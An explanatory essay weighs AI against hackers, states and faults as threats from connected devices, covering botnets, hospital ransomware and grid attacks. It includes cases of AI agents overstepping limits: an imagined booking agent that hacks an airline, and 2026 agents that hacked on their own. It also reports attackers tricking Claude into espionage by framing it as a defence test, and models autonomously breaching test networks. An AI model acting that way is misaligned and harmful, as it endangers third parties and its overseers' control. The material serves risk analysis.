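# Could Artificial Intelligence Become the Main Threat from Connected Technology?

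## What is connected technology, and what would make AI its main threat?

Connected technology means computers and physical devices that exchange data or take commands over a network. It includes phones, laptops, cars, hospital monitors, factory machines and power stations. Most worry about it has centred on hackers, governments that spy on or sabotage one another, and ordinary faults. Some researchers and company leaders now argue that artificial intelligence (AI) acting on its own could become a bigger threat than any of these.

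The idea is older than today's AI. In 2015 Stephen Balkam, head of the Family Online Safety Institute, asked in the World Economic Forum's *What happens when the Internet of Things becomes artificially intelligent?* whether self-programming computers might one day send hostile orders to the chips in everyday objects. He thought there was perhaps no great cause for alarm. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) reported a more urgent warning from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that a swarm of AI programs might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

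Whether AI is the main threat depends partly on the facts and partly on two choices people make before looking at them: which disasters to attribute to AI, and what to measure when ranking threats.

### How connected devices act on the world

The everyday and industrial objects within connected technology make up the Internet of Things. The term has no single generally accepted definition, according to *Frequently Asked Questions*, a page from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's own test for a device, which Congress adopted in a 2020 law, requires at least one network interface, such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, and at least one sensor or actuator. A sensor measures something in the world, while an actuator, such as a motor, valve or switch, turns a computer's command into a physical effect. NIST's examples include heart monitors, self-driving cars, smart factories and the smart electric grid.

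A smart thermostat shows how the parts work together. Its sensor measures the room temperature at 17 degrees. A processor, in the device or in a distant data centre, compares that with the 20 degrees the owner set and sends a command to a switch, which starts the furnace. As the room warms, the sensor takes new readings and the loop repeats without anyone watching. An intruder can turn on the furnace by interfering at any point in this loop, whether by faking a temperature reading, changing the processor's rules or forging a command.

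In his February 2016 essay *The Internet of Things Will Be the World's Biggest Robot*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier applied the loop of sensing, thinking and acting to the whole internet. He described sensors as its eyes and ears, actuators as its hands and feet, and the computing in between as its brain. He considered anything that does all three a robot, so he concluded that people were building a "world-sized robot" without realising it.

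A year later, Schneier explained in *Click Here to Kill Everyone* how the danger grows when computers can act on the physical world. A modern car contains more than 100 computers, and software processes every turn of the wheel and press of the pedal before the car responds. Computer security had mostly dealt with keeping data secret. Once computers control physical objects, an attacker who alters data or stops a device can injure people, and a pacemaker crash can kill the patient.

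This robot has no single mind. Companies and governments control large parts of it, ordinary owners control small parts, and its overall behaviour results from the interaction of millions of small goals. Nobody designed it as a whole, which makes it hard to predict, but also means nobody can give the whole robot an order. Harming homes, hospitals and power grids at once requires a weakness they share or something to coordinate the attack.

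AI might supply either. In *The World as a Robot*, Schneier (2023) predicted that engineers would connect language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to sensors and actuators. Control of those models would then matter a great deal, as control of an agency would if it employed every lawyer in an industry. Much of this had happened by June 2026. In *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves*, Schneier (2026) described AI models that trade stocks, make purchases and control physical systems.

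That is still far from a single AI controlling the whole robot. How much harm a model could do depends on where people use it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) highlights the systems it works with, the channels through which it can affect the world, and the actions it is allowed to take. For example, the same model may advise a grid engineer in one setting and operate the breakers in another.

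### Agents, swarms and other terms

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line, with little or no human oversight. For example, a system that opens an airline's website, picks a seat and pays for it is an agent, but a chatbot that explains how to book a flight is not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) cautions in its glossary that not all authors use such terms in the same way.

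A swarm is many AI agents working at once and sharing information. Many swarms do office work. *Agent swarms*, from the British environment department Defra, describes a coordinating program and three specialist agents that reviewed farming policy documents. One agent looked for unclear writing, one for missing information and one for vague requirements. A person had to approve the result.

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The term describes only the system's ability, not what the system would use it for.

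Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want. It can arise without anyone noticing. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe in the safety report, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent had seemed to work perfectly in training because going to that spot had always got it the coin.

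An open-weight model is an AI model whose files anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. The *Singapore Consensus* puts such models three to 12 months behind the best closed ones. The company behind a closed model can watch how customers use it and cut them off. Once an open-weight model is released, nobody can cut off its users, and they can remove its safeguards fairly easily.

### Tool, faulty component or independent actor

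AI can contribute to a disaster as a tool in human hands, a faulty component, or an actor pursuing aims its operators did not choose. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, draws much the same distinctions, based on who, if anyone, intends harm.

In misuse, the user intends harm, as when a hacker gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. A mistake causes harm that nobody intended. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line and cause a blackout because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, though the paper deliberately uses "knowingly" in a loose sense. The paper also describes structural risks, in which people, organisations and AI systems interact badly and no single one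 is at fault. If connected technology is a world-sized robot without a mind, it would be a natural place for such risks.

AI counts as a source of danger alongside hackers and governments only when it acts independently. If a criminal gang uses AI to shut down a hospital, the gang chose the target, so the deaths count as harm from hackers even if the attack would have failed without AI. If a grid controller overloads a line, the deaths count as harm from faults. This rule is only a counting convention, but it matters because counting every AI-assisted crime under AI can make AI the main threat by definition.

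Defenders also have reason to keep the roles apart, because an independent actor may try another route when they block the first. A faulty component won't, so ordinary engineering works on it. Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, partly because testing and similar practices already work well when there is no adversary.

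A remedy for one risk can also worsen another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. An AI system that reliably does what people ask may also do so for people with terrible aims.

Some real cases will be hard to classify, because people's requests leave out almost everything they take for granted. Schneier gives the example of someone who asks for coffee and does not think to add that it should not be taken from a stranger. In another imagined case, a traveller asks an AI agent to book a seat on a sold-out flight, and the agent hacks the airline. The traveller wanted the seat but would have been appalled by the hacking. One can call that agent a faulty component, since it misread an instruction, or an actor, since it chose and committed a crime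 that nobody had asked for.

Reactions to the "rogue" AI agents of 2026 split along this line. Vishal Misra, a computing professor, told Ortutay that the agents did exactly what their training had taught them to do and that security around the test environments was extremely lax, which would put the fault with people. But in a speech that August to the hacker conference DEF CON, Schneier (2026) said that AIs that hack on their own, "not even maliciously", were potentially more destabilising than people who hack AI systems or hack with AI's help.

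Classifications also differ. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it. The *International AI Safety Report* lists this under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. For ranking threats, what the system does probably matters more than how it is classified or whether it is malicious. If it keeps choosing harmful steps that no person chose, and finds new ones when defenders respond, they face the same problem as they would with a hacker.

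### What "main" can mean

A threat can rank first by the harm it does now, the worst harm it could do, or its expected future harm. Harm done now is a count of deaths, injuries and losses over some recent period. Anyone with good records can check it, but it counts any danger that has not yet caused harm as zero. Worst possible harm ignores likelihood, so a far-fetched route to human extinction ranks equally with a probable one. Expected future harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. This measure is closest to how Bengio and colleagues define risk in the safety report, as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm.

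The measures can rank the same threats differently. In an invented example, threat A kills 1,000 people every year, while threat B has never happened but would kill a billion people if it did. A ranks first on harm done now, and B ranks first on worst possible harm. Which ranks first on expected harm depends on *p*, the probability that B happens in a given year. B's expected toll is *p* × 1 billion deaths a year, which exceeds A's toll if *p* is greater than one in a million.

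| Yearly probability of B | B's expected deaths per year | Compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | One tenth |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | Equal |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 times |

The ranking can therefore depend on a probability that nobody can measure directly. Even a century without B would barely help distinguish a *p* of one in a million from a *p* of one in a thousand, although B's expected toll is a thousand times larger in the second case. The chance of such a century is 99.99% in the first case and still about 90% in the second. For AI on networks, the record covers only a few years, and the systems change so fast that last year's record may be a poor guide to next year.

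B can have a higher expected toll than A even for someone who thinks B is almost certainly impossible. If a person is 99% sure that B is impossible and gives a 1% chance that *p* is one in a thousand, the average yearly probability is one in 100,000. B's expected toll is then 10,000 deaths a year, ten times A's.

A serious objection to such sums is that they let speculative dangers crowd out known ones. Anyone can invent a catastrophe with a death toll so large that even a tiny probability puts it ahead of real problems, and there is no limit to how many can be invented. Meanwhile, A kills a thousand people every year, and the measures that would save them may be cheap and proven.

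The usual reply is that leaving B out of the sum assigns it a probability of zero, which nobody has evidence for. Even ranking B below A means assuming that *p* is under one in a million, which is a bold claim about a new technology.

The reply shows that B needs some number, but it doesn't help anyone choose one. A ranking of threats is also not enough to determine how to spend money. If a known programme would halve A's toll, and nobody knows how to make B less likely, a government could believe that B is the larger threat and still sensibly pay for the programme first.

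Governments also cannot wait for the numbers to become clear. Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Shah and colleagues accept that developers must prepare for severe harms before clear evidence arrives, because letting one happen first would be unacceptable. But they prioritize dangers for which they can foresee how AI would gain the necessary abilities, and they leave more speculative dangers to future research. In 2025, they counted the novel risks of superintelligence among the speculative ones.

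## How much harm have hackers, governments and faults caused so far?

Hackers, governments and faults have caused billions of dollars in losses through connected technology, but few deaths that anyone can confidently trace to them. AI would have to exceed this toll to be the main threat by current harm. Nobody has yet shut down a whole country's power, water or transport through its computers. That may be because societies recover well, or because the most capable attackers have held back.

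### Botnets of hijacked devices

A botnet is a set of hijacked devices under common control. Criminals often use botnets for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with so much traffic that real users cannot get through.

Mirai, a botnet that appeared in August 2016, consisted mainly of home routers, cameras and video recorders. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, explains how it spread. Each infected device contacted random internet addresses to find others that accepted remote logins, then tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62. This relied on owners never having changed the factory settings. When a pair worked, the device reported it to a server, and a separate program logged in and installed Mirai. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and peaked at about 600,000. Restarting a device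 removed the infection but did not change the weak password.

On 21 October 2016, attackers used a version of Mirai to flood Dyn, a company that translated website names into the numeric addresses browsers need. Twitter, Netflix, PayPal and many other sites failed together because they all relied on Dyn. Kephart reports in *The DDoS Attack on Dyn’s DNS Infrastructure* that, at the height of the attack, about 75% of one monitoring company's test points got no answer from Dyn. Dyn said in a statement copied to the Interesting People mailing list that its engineers stopped the first wave in about two hours and the second in just over one.

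The attackers were aiming at a much smaller target. One of them, a minor at the time, was trying to knock Sony's PlayStation games network offline, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Individual Pleads Guilty to Participating in Internet-of-Things Cyberattack in 2016*. Sony estimated that it lost about $2.7 million in net revenue. Early accounts exaggerated the size of the botnet. Pew Research Center (2017) reported tens of millions of devices, but the data that Dyn gave Antonakakis and colleagues contained about 107,000 addresses.

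Botnets have since become far more powerful. The Hacker News (2026) reported that an attack by the Aisuru/Kimwolf botnet reached 31.4 terabits per second in November 2025. That beat the record of 29.7 terabits described in Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet*, and was about 50 times as large as Mirai's largest attack on the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs. But it lasted only 35 seconds and Cloudflare, which protects websites from such attacks, blocked it automatically, so the size of an attack is a poor guide to the harm it does.

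In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities disrupted Aisuru, KimWolf and two other botnets, which had together hijacked more than three million devices. Their operators had rented them out to other criminals. Some victims lost tens of thousands of dollars, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026).

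The operation's effect is unclear. In its report on the first half of the year, Cloudflare (2026) counted 805 attacks above one terabit per second in the second quarter, more than six times as many as in the first. The number fell to 251 in the third quarter. In its next report, Cloudflare (2026) suggested that the police action might explain the fall, but attacks had surged straight after that action, which makes the explanation less convincing. New botnets were also appearing by then.

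### Ransomware and deaths in hospitals

Ransomware locks victims out of their computers until they pay. In a hospital, staff may lose access to patient records, scans and test results all at once, and may have to work on paper and send ambulances elsewhere. Attackers usually get in through deceptive emails or through known flaws in software that the hospital has not updated.

The best evidence on deaths comes from *Hacked to Pieces*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay. The paper links 74 attacks, affecting 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021, to the records of Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. It compares each attacked hospital with others in the same state, but leaves nearby hospitals out of this comparison because they take in patients the attacked hospital turns away.

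Patient numbers at the attacked hospitals fell by 17–25% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Deaths rose among people who were already in hospital when the attack began. The version of the paper published in 2026 put the increase at 34–38%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). A rise in deaths wasn't obvious beforehand, since earlier research had found that American hospitals often give treatment that does patients no good.

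SecureWorld (2024) reported from an earlier draft that about three in 100 Medicare patients in hospital normally die, and about four in 100 die during an attack. The draft estimated that attacks killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients over the six years, or roughly seven to 11 a year. The full toll is probably higher, because the estimate excludes patients with other insurance or none.

Nobody can say which patients these were, because the researchers estimated how many more people died than would have died without the attacks, and most of those who died during an attack would have died anyway. In 2020 German prosecutors investigated the death of a woman whose ambulance had to bypass Düsseldorf's university hospital during a ransomware attack, but they could not show that the delay killed her. In 2025 a London hospital trust said that a long wait for a blood test, caused by the previous year's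 attack on its testing supplier, Synnovis, had contributed to a patient's death.

Such cases are harder to find because hospitals are reluctant to talk about attacks (Michigan Public, 2023). A death after an attack may also have another cause. Krebs on Security (2019) reported a Vanderbilt University study that linked data breaches to as many as 36 extra deaths per 10,000 heart attacks a year. Suspected heart attack patients at the affected hospitals waited 2.7 minutes longer for a heart scan. The researchers connected the slower care with the hospitals' efforts to fix their security, so some of the deaths may have resulted from those fixes rather than the breaches themselves. McGlave and colleagues pointed out that the official breach records also include incidents as minor as a misplaced laptop.

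### Sabotage and spying by governments

Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010, destroyed about 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran was using to enrich uranium at Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither country has admitted responsibility.

Stuxnet was a worm, malicious software that spreads between machines without a person directing each step. It exploited several previously unknown flaws in Windows and probably reached the isolated network of the plant at Natanz on a USB stick. There it changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. It also infected about 100,000 computers worldwide but left almost all of them unharmed. Its developers had programmed it to act only on equipment matching the plant's, and to stop spreading in June 2012.

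The first confirmed power cut caused by hackers happened on 23 December 2015, when about 225,000 customers in Ukraine lost electricity. The hackers had sent infected email attachments to power company staff months earlier and stolen their passwords. On the day, they took over the operators' controls and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. A year later, hackers used purpose-built software to cut about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for an hour, and engineers again restored it manually. Nobody has confirmed any deaths from either attack.

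The United States has charged officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over the two power cuts and NotPetya, probably the costliest cyberattack in history. In June 2017 the NotPetya hackers hid a worm in an update for M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program. The worm spread inside company networks using stolen passwords and a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already fixed but many firms had not patched. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but paying the ransom did not restore the files.

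The White House put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. The Danish shipping company Maersk spent ten days reinstalling 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. It had lost almost every copy of the directory that controlled access to its network, and one survived only because a power cut had disconnected an office in Ghana.

Two Chinese campaigns have caused much less visible damage. The hackers known as Volt Typhoon got into American communications, energy, transport and water networks, and stayed in some of them for at least five years. In February 2024 US agencies warned that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. They mostly used administrative tools already on the victims' computers, which made them hard to spot, and hid their traffic by sending it through hijacked home and office routers. The FBI removed the malicious software from hundreds of these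 routers, many of which were too old to receive security updates. There is no public evidence that Volt Typhoon has shut down any of these services.

In Salt Typhoon, a spying campaign that became public in 2024, hackers broke into at least nine American telecoms companies, partly through known flaws in network equipment. They took call records and some political figures' communications. By August 2025 the FBI had counted victims in 80 countries. China denies involvement in both Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon. The financial cost of the two campaigns is unclear, and outsiders cannot be sure that defenders have removed all the hackers. Volt Typhoon matters mainly as a possible source of future harm, so it adds little to a count of harm done so far.

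### A faulty update

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Few attackers have caused as much disruption. The computers were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many were at airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services. CrowdStrike's software runs so deep inside Windows that an error in it can stop a computer from starting.

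CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians still had to repair many of the crashed computers one by one. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated that the largest US firms lost $5.4 billion. This is about half the figure for NotPetya, though the two estimates cover different victims. Both disasters spread through an update from a trusted supplier.

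The CrowdStrike outage forced hospitals to postpone procedures, but nobody has confirmed that it caused a death. In September 2025, a botched firewall upgrade at the Australian phone company Optus blocked hundreds of emergency calls, and officials linked at least two deaths to the failure. That link is easier to establish than in most hospital cases because the fault stopped people in immediate danger from reaching help.

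### What forecasters expected

Some early forecasts were much more dramatic. In 2014 Europol, the European Union's police agency, repeated a security firm's prediction that someone would commit the first murder through a hacked internet-connected device by the end of that year. No confirmed case is publicly known. In June 2016 Schneier guessed that connectivity was close to its "high-water mark" and that within a few years growing dangers would have people choosing what to disconnect, Pew Research Center reported.

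That summer, Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technologists and scholars whether attacks would lead significant numbers of people to disconnect within the next decade. Of the 1,201 who responded, 15% said yes and 85% expected people to become more connected. Elon University's *The 2016 Survey* says the sample was not representative, because the organisers invited people known for their work or predictions and let them choose whether to answer.

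The majority was right. Pew cited an estimate of 8.4 billion connected things in 2017, and industry estimates for 2025 were around 20 billion. Some companies had expected much faster growth, and Elon University listed forecasts of 75 billion and 100 billion connections by 2025.

But many who expected people to stay connected also expected serious harm. David Karger, a computer scientist at MIT, predicted "highly visible and severe incidents" and thought people would keep choosing convenience over safety. An anonymous professor expected the damage to become routine, as with terrorism. These forecasts fit the following decade well.

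Others were less accurate about where the harm would come from. One respondent called the Internet of Things "a cyberphysical security disaster in the making", in comments published by Pew Research Center. Hijacked cameras and routers became a lasting nuisance, but NotPetya and the CrowdStrike update caused billions of dollars of damage mainly through ordinary office computers and servers. David Krieger, who directed a Swiss research institute, argued that system crashes were a greater threat than cyberwar or crime. The CrowdStrike outage makes his view look more plausible than it did in 2016, but the NotPetya attack probably cost more, and the best estimates of deaths are for ransomware.

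### Resilience or restraint?

The quick recoveries suggest societies are resilient. Dyn was working again within hours, Ukrainian engineers could bypass their computers, and Maersk rebuilt its network in ten days. In the American study, hospitals near an attacked one took in most of the patients it turned away, and the study found no sign of extra deaths among those hospitals' own patients. Physical safety features can also limit what an intruder can do to a plant.

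Some of this resilience depended on luck or on conditions that may not last. Maersk needed the surviving copy in Ghana. A power company that has automated its substations and cut its field staff might take much longer than Ukraine's to restore supply by hand. The CrowdStrike update left the data on the crashed computers intact, but an attacker who controlled the same update system could have tried to erase it.

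There is also good evidence that attackers hold back. Stuxnet's creators limited what it could damage, and Volt Typhoon has apparently never used its access to disrupt anything. Governments have reasons for restraint, since attacking another country's power grid could start a war and would reveal access that took years to gain. Criminals have financial reasons, since ransomware gangs want their victims to survive and pay, and botnet owners earn money by renting out the devices they have infected.

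Russia's war on Ukraine is the best test of the two explanations. Russia had little reason to spare Ukraine's infrastructure after the full-scale invasion of 2022, so if restraint were the main thing preventing catastrophe, hackers should have done enormous damage. Defenders stopped an attack on the grid in April 2022, but hackers caused a power cut that October. In December 2023 they wrecked much of the network of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and cut off about 24 million customers, many of them for days. But missiles and drones did far more damage to the power system than hackers did.

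The 2016 attack on Kyiv cut power for an hour, but the attackers may have intended to do much more damage. The security company Dragos later concluded that they had also tried to disable protective equipment, so that engineers would damage the grid when they turned the power back on. That part of the attack failed.

This suggests that even skilled attackers who want to cause severe, lasting harm through networks find it difficult. But Ukraine had years of practice and a great deal of foreign help, and its resilience probably explains more of the outcome there than any restraint by its attackers. Volt Typhoon has not shown how much harm it could do in the United States, where restraint may be the main reason such harm has not occurred.

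The difference matters for judging new kinds of attacker, including AI. Backups and manual controls can limit the damage from any attacker, as long as people can repair systems faster than the attacker breaks them. An attacker's restraint protects people only while the attacker fears retaliation or wants to be paid.

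## Does AI remove the need for people to direct each attack?

AI agents can do most of the work of breaking into a network, and in tests the best ones now do all of it once someone sets the goal. In the AI-assisted attacks that investigators have described, people still chose the targets and decided what to do with the results. But the number of skilled people may no longer limit the number of attacks.

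### The control bottleneck

Attackers have long had to choose between reaching many machines and adapting to each one. Self-spreading software can reach hundreds of thousands of machines, but it only does what it was programmed to do. Mirai, for example, could not look for another way into a device whose owner had changed the factory password. A skilled team can look for another way in, but the hackers who cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015 needed months to prepare attacks on a few power companies.

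The control bottleneck is the limit on attacks set by the number of skilled people available to direct them. In its simplest form:

attacks per year = available human hours / human hours needed per attack

A group of 20 operators who each work 2,000 hours a year has 40,000 working hours. If each attack takes 200 hours, the group can carry out 200 attacks a year. If AI does 90% of the work, each attack takes 20 human hours and the group can carry out 2,000 a year.

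| Share of work done by AI | Human hours per attack | Attacks per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 |
| 80% | 40 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 20 | 2,000 |
| 99% | 2 | 20,000 |
| All | 0 | Human hours set no limit |

Automating the last few per cent of the work adds the most attacks. Automating the first 80% adds 800 a year, while going from 90% to 99% adds 18,000. If an attack needs no human hours, the formula stops working because it would mean dividing by zero. Money, computing power and the strength of defences then limit the number of attacks.

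An attacker with such a system could reach as many machines as a worm can and adapt the attack as a human team would. If a defence stopped one agent, that agent could try another method, and thousands of others could be doing the same elsewhere.

The formula counts attempted attacks, whether or not they succeed, and people can easily overestimate how many hours AI saves. If the operators in the 90% case had to spend another 20 hours per attack checking the AI's work, they would be back to 1,000 attacks a year. Human time can therefore remain a major limit on the number of attacks if the AI is unreliable, even when it does nearly all the technical work.

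### A spying campaign carried out mostly by AI

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its AI tool for programmers, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a handful of them. Anthropic was highly confident that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group.

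The attackers chose the targets and tricked Claude, the AI model behind the tool, into treating the work as a test of defences. Claude then explored the networks, found weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to a spy. In a shorter account on its website, Anthropic said people made perhaps four to six important decisions per hacking campaign, including approving a break-in and choosing which data to take. In one example from the full report, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

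Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. If that saved the same share of human time, the group could attack five to ten times as many targets with the same staff.

It probably saved less, because Claude made mistakes. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check everything it claimed. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

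The estimate also covers only part of the operation. Anthropic could see what the attackers did with Claude, but not the hours they spent building the system around it, choosing targets or using what they stole. They also appear to have later handed their access to other teams. The account on Anthropic's website nevertheless attributed 80–90% of "the campaign" to AI, a broader claim than the report's. A day after publishing that account, the company corrected its statement that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The AI had made thousands in all, often several per second.

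Some security professionals were unconvinced. The report named no victims and left out technical traces, such as network addresses, that would have let other defenders look for the same attackers. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised this omission. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, told the news site Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, suggested that the report's real aim was to frighten governments into regulating open-weight models out of existence. Meta had released such models, so both Meta and the report's publisher had a commercial interest in how people interpreted the report.

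These objections cast more doubt on the 80–90% figure than on the basic account. In 2025, it was reasonable to doubt that a model could do this much of an attack, but tests since then have made that doubt much harder to justify.

### A test without human help

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures their hacking ability on simulated company networks. AISI reported that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get all the way through one of these networks, called The Last Ones. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, and the network was small and weakly defended.

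By December, two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder network called Zero Energy, gaining administrative control of the part that held a fictional company's research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says nobody had deliberately planted a way in. SpecterOps, a security company, helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design.

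GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the 12th, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The models received only the goal. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier test networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At $168 a run, $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 attempts.

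That does not mean it would pay for 6,000 attempts on real companies with the same chance of success. Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack:

- OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, so the results do not show what members of the public could do with the models.
- Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system was responding to alarms.
- A Windows feature that helps protect passwords was off because it worked badly in the simulation.
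- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- An error in the network's setup let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.
- The goal was narrow. The models did not have to steal a particular file, damage anything or stay hidden for months.
- The network was small and kept everything on the company's own machines, while most organisations also depend on cloud services.

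The lack of responders is probably the most important difference, because fifteen hours gives a good security team time to notice an intruder and disconnect the machines it has reached. Other differences made the test harder for the models. The network had no real employees to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that give attackers an easy way into many companies. AISI also thought a larger budget, better supporting software or a human partner could improve the results.

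The models are less reliable on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests of whether models could find previously unknown flaws in real products. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none in the top category, "Elite". An attacker targeting one well-protected system may therefore still need human experts, but one willing to attack any of a thousand companies can tolerate many failures.

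Nobody can cut criminals off from open-weight models. AISI found that such models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If that gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra some time in 2027. But AISI cautioned that its comparison could not predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps in ability.

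### The attacks of autumn 2026

At the start of November 2026, British officials were seeing a surge in newly discovered software flaws but no matching rise in attacks that used them. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, still warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements are compatible because these attacks mostly relied on familiar weaknesses rather than new flaws. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining software designed for testing an organisation's own defences with cheap open-weight models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. The resulting agents worked faster than people,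 searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also "noisy" and so easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later tools might be stealthier.

The agency said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. A forgotten password or an unprotected connection might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an agent can find it in minutes. This suggests that many organisations had been relying on the control bottleneck, which left attackers too little time to look for such weaknesses, and they are now losing that protection.

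In a November alert reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free program that lets an AI agent probe a network. It said that attackers had been using the program since at least August and that some had gained high-level access to a network in under three hours. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) extended the warning to similar tools on 5 December. The US government now uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the title does not mean that the attackers had a system far better than the best humans.

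The FBI gave no total number of attacks. Skinner (2026) reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said only that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Without totals, nobody can calculate how much AI has increased the number of attacks or how many succeeded.

The reports agree on the direction, however, and the FBI's account suggests that AI is changing both parts of the formula. It reduces the human hours needed per attack. It also increases the hours available, because people with little technical skill, not only experts, can now attack several targets at once.

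Withdrawing a tool does not reverse this. ARTEX's developer took it off the software-sharing site GitHub in October, but copies kept spreading. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) describes a count of 8,427 ARTEX control pages exposed to the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belonged to researchers and companies testing their own defences, so the count does not show how many attackers there were.

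### Do defenders gain as much?

Defenders are also short of skilled people, and AI saves them time too. Horne said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. After attackers used Claude to carry out the spying campaign, Anthropic used Claude to analyse the data from it.

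There are historical reasons to expect attackers and defenders to end up evenly matched. According to a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, similar fears arose in the 2000s, when programs that automated parts of hacking became widely available. Attackers used them, but serious defenders adopted them for their own testing, and human skill still mattered. But an agent that can run a whole attack is a bigger change, because those programs still needed a person to decide what to do with each result.

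For now, attackers probably gain more from AI than defenders. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects this at least in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* says that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. One reason is that mistakes do far more harm to defenders. An attacker's agent can fail at 99 companies and still make money from the hundredth, but a defender's agent that wrongly disconnects a hospital's computers causes the same disruption an attacker might. The CrowdStrike update showed how much damage trusted security software can cause by accident.

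Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. The NCSC has warned that using AI to look for flaws can make an organisation less secure if it has no process for fixing them, according to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. A software company can update millions of phones overnight, but a factory may have to stop production to install an update, and many old routers and cameras will never receive another. AI may eventually make new software much safer while leaving these devices as exposed as before, or more so.

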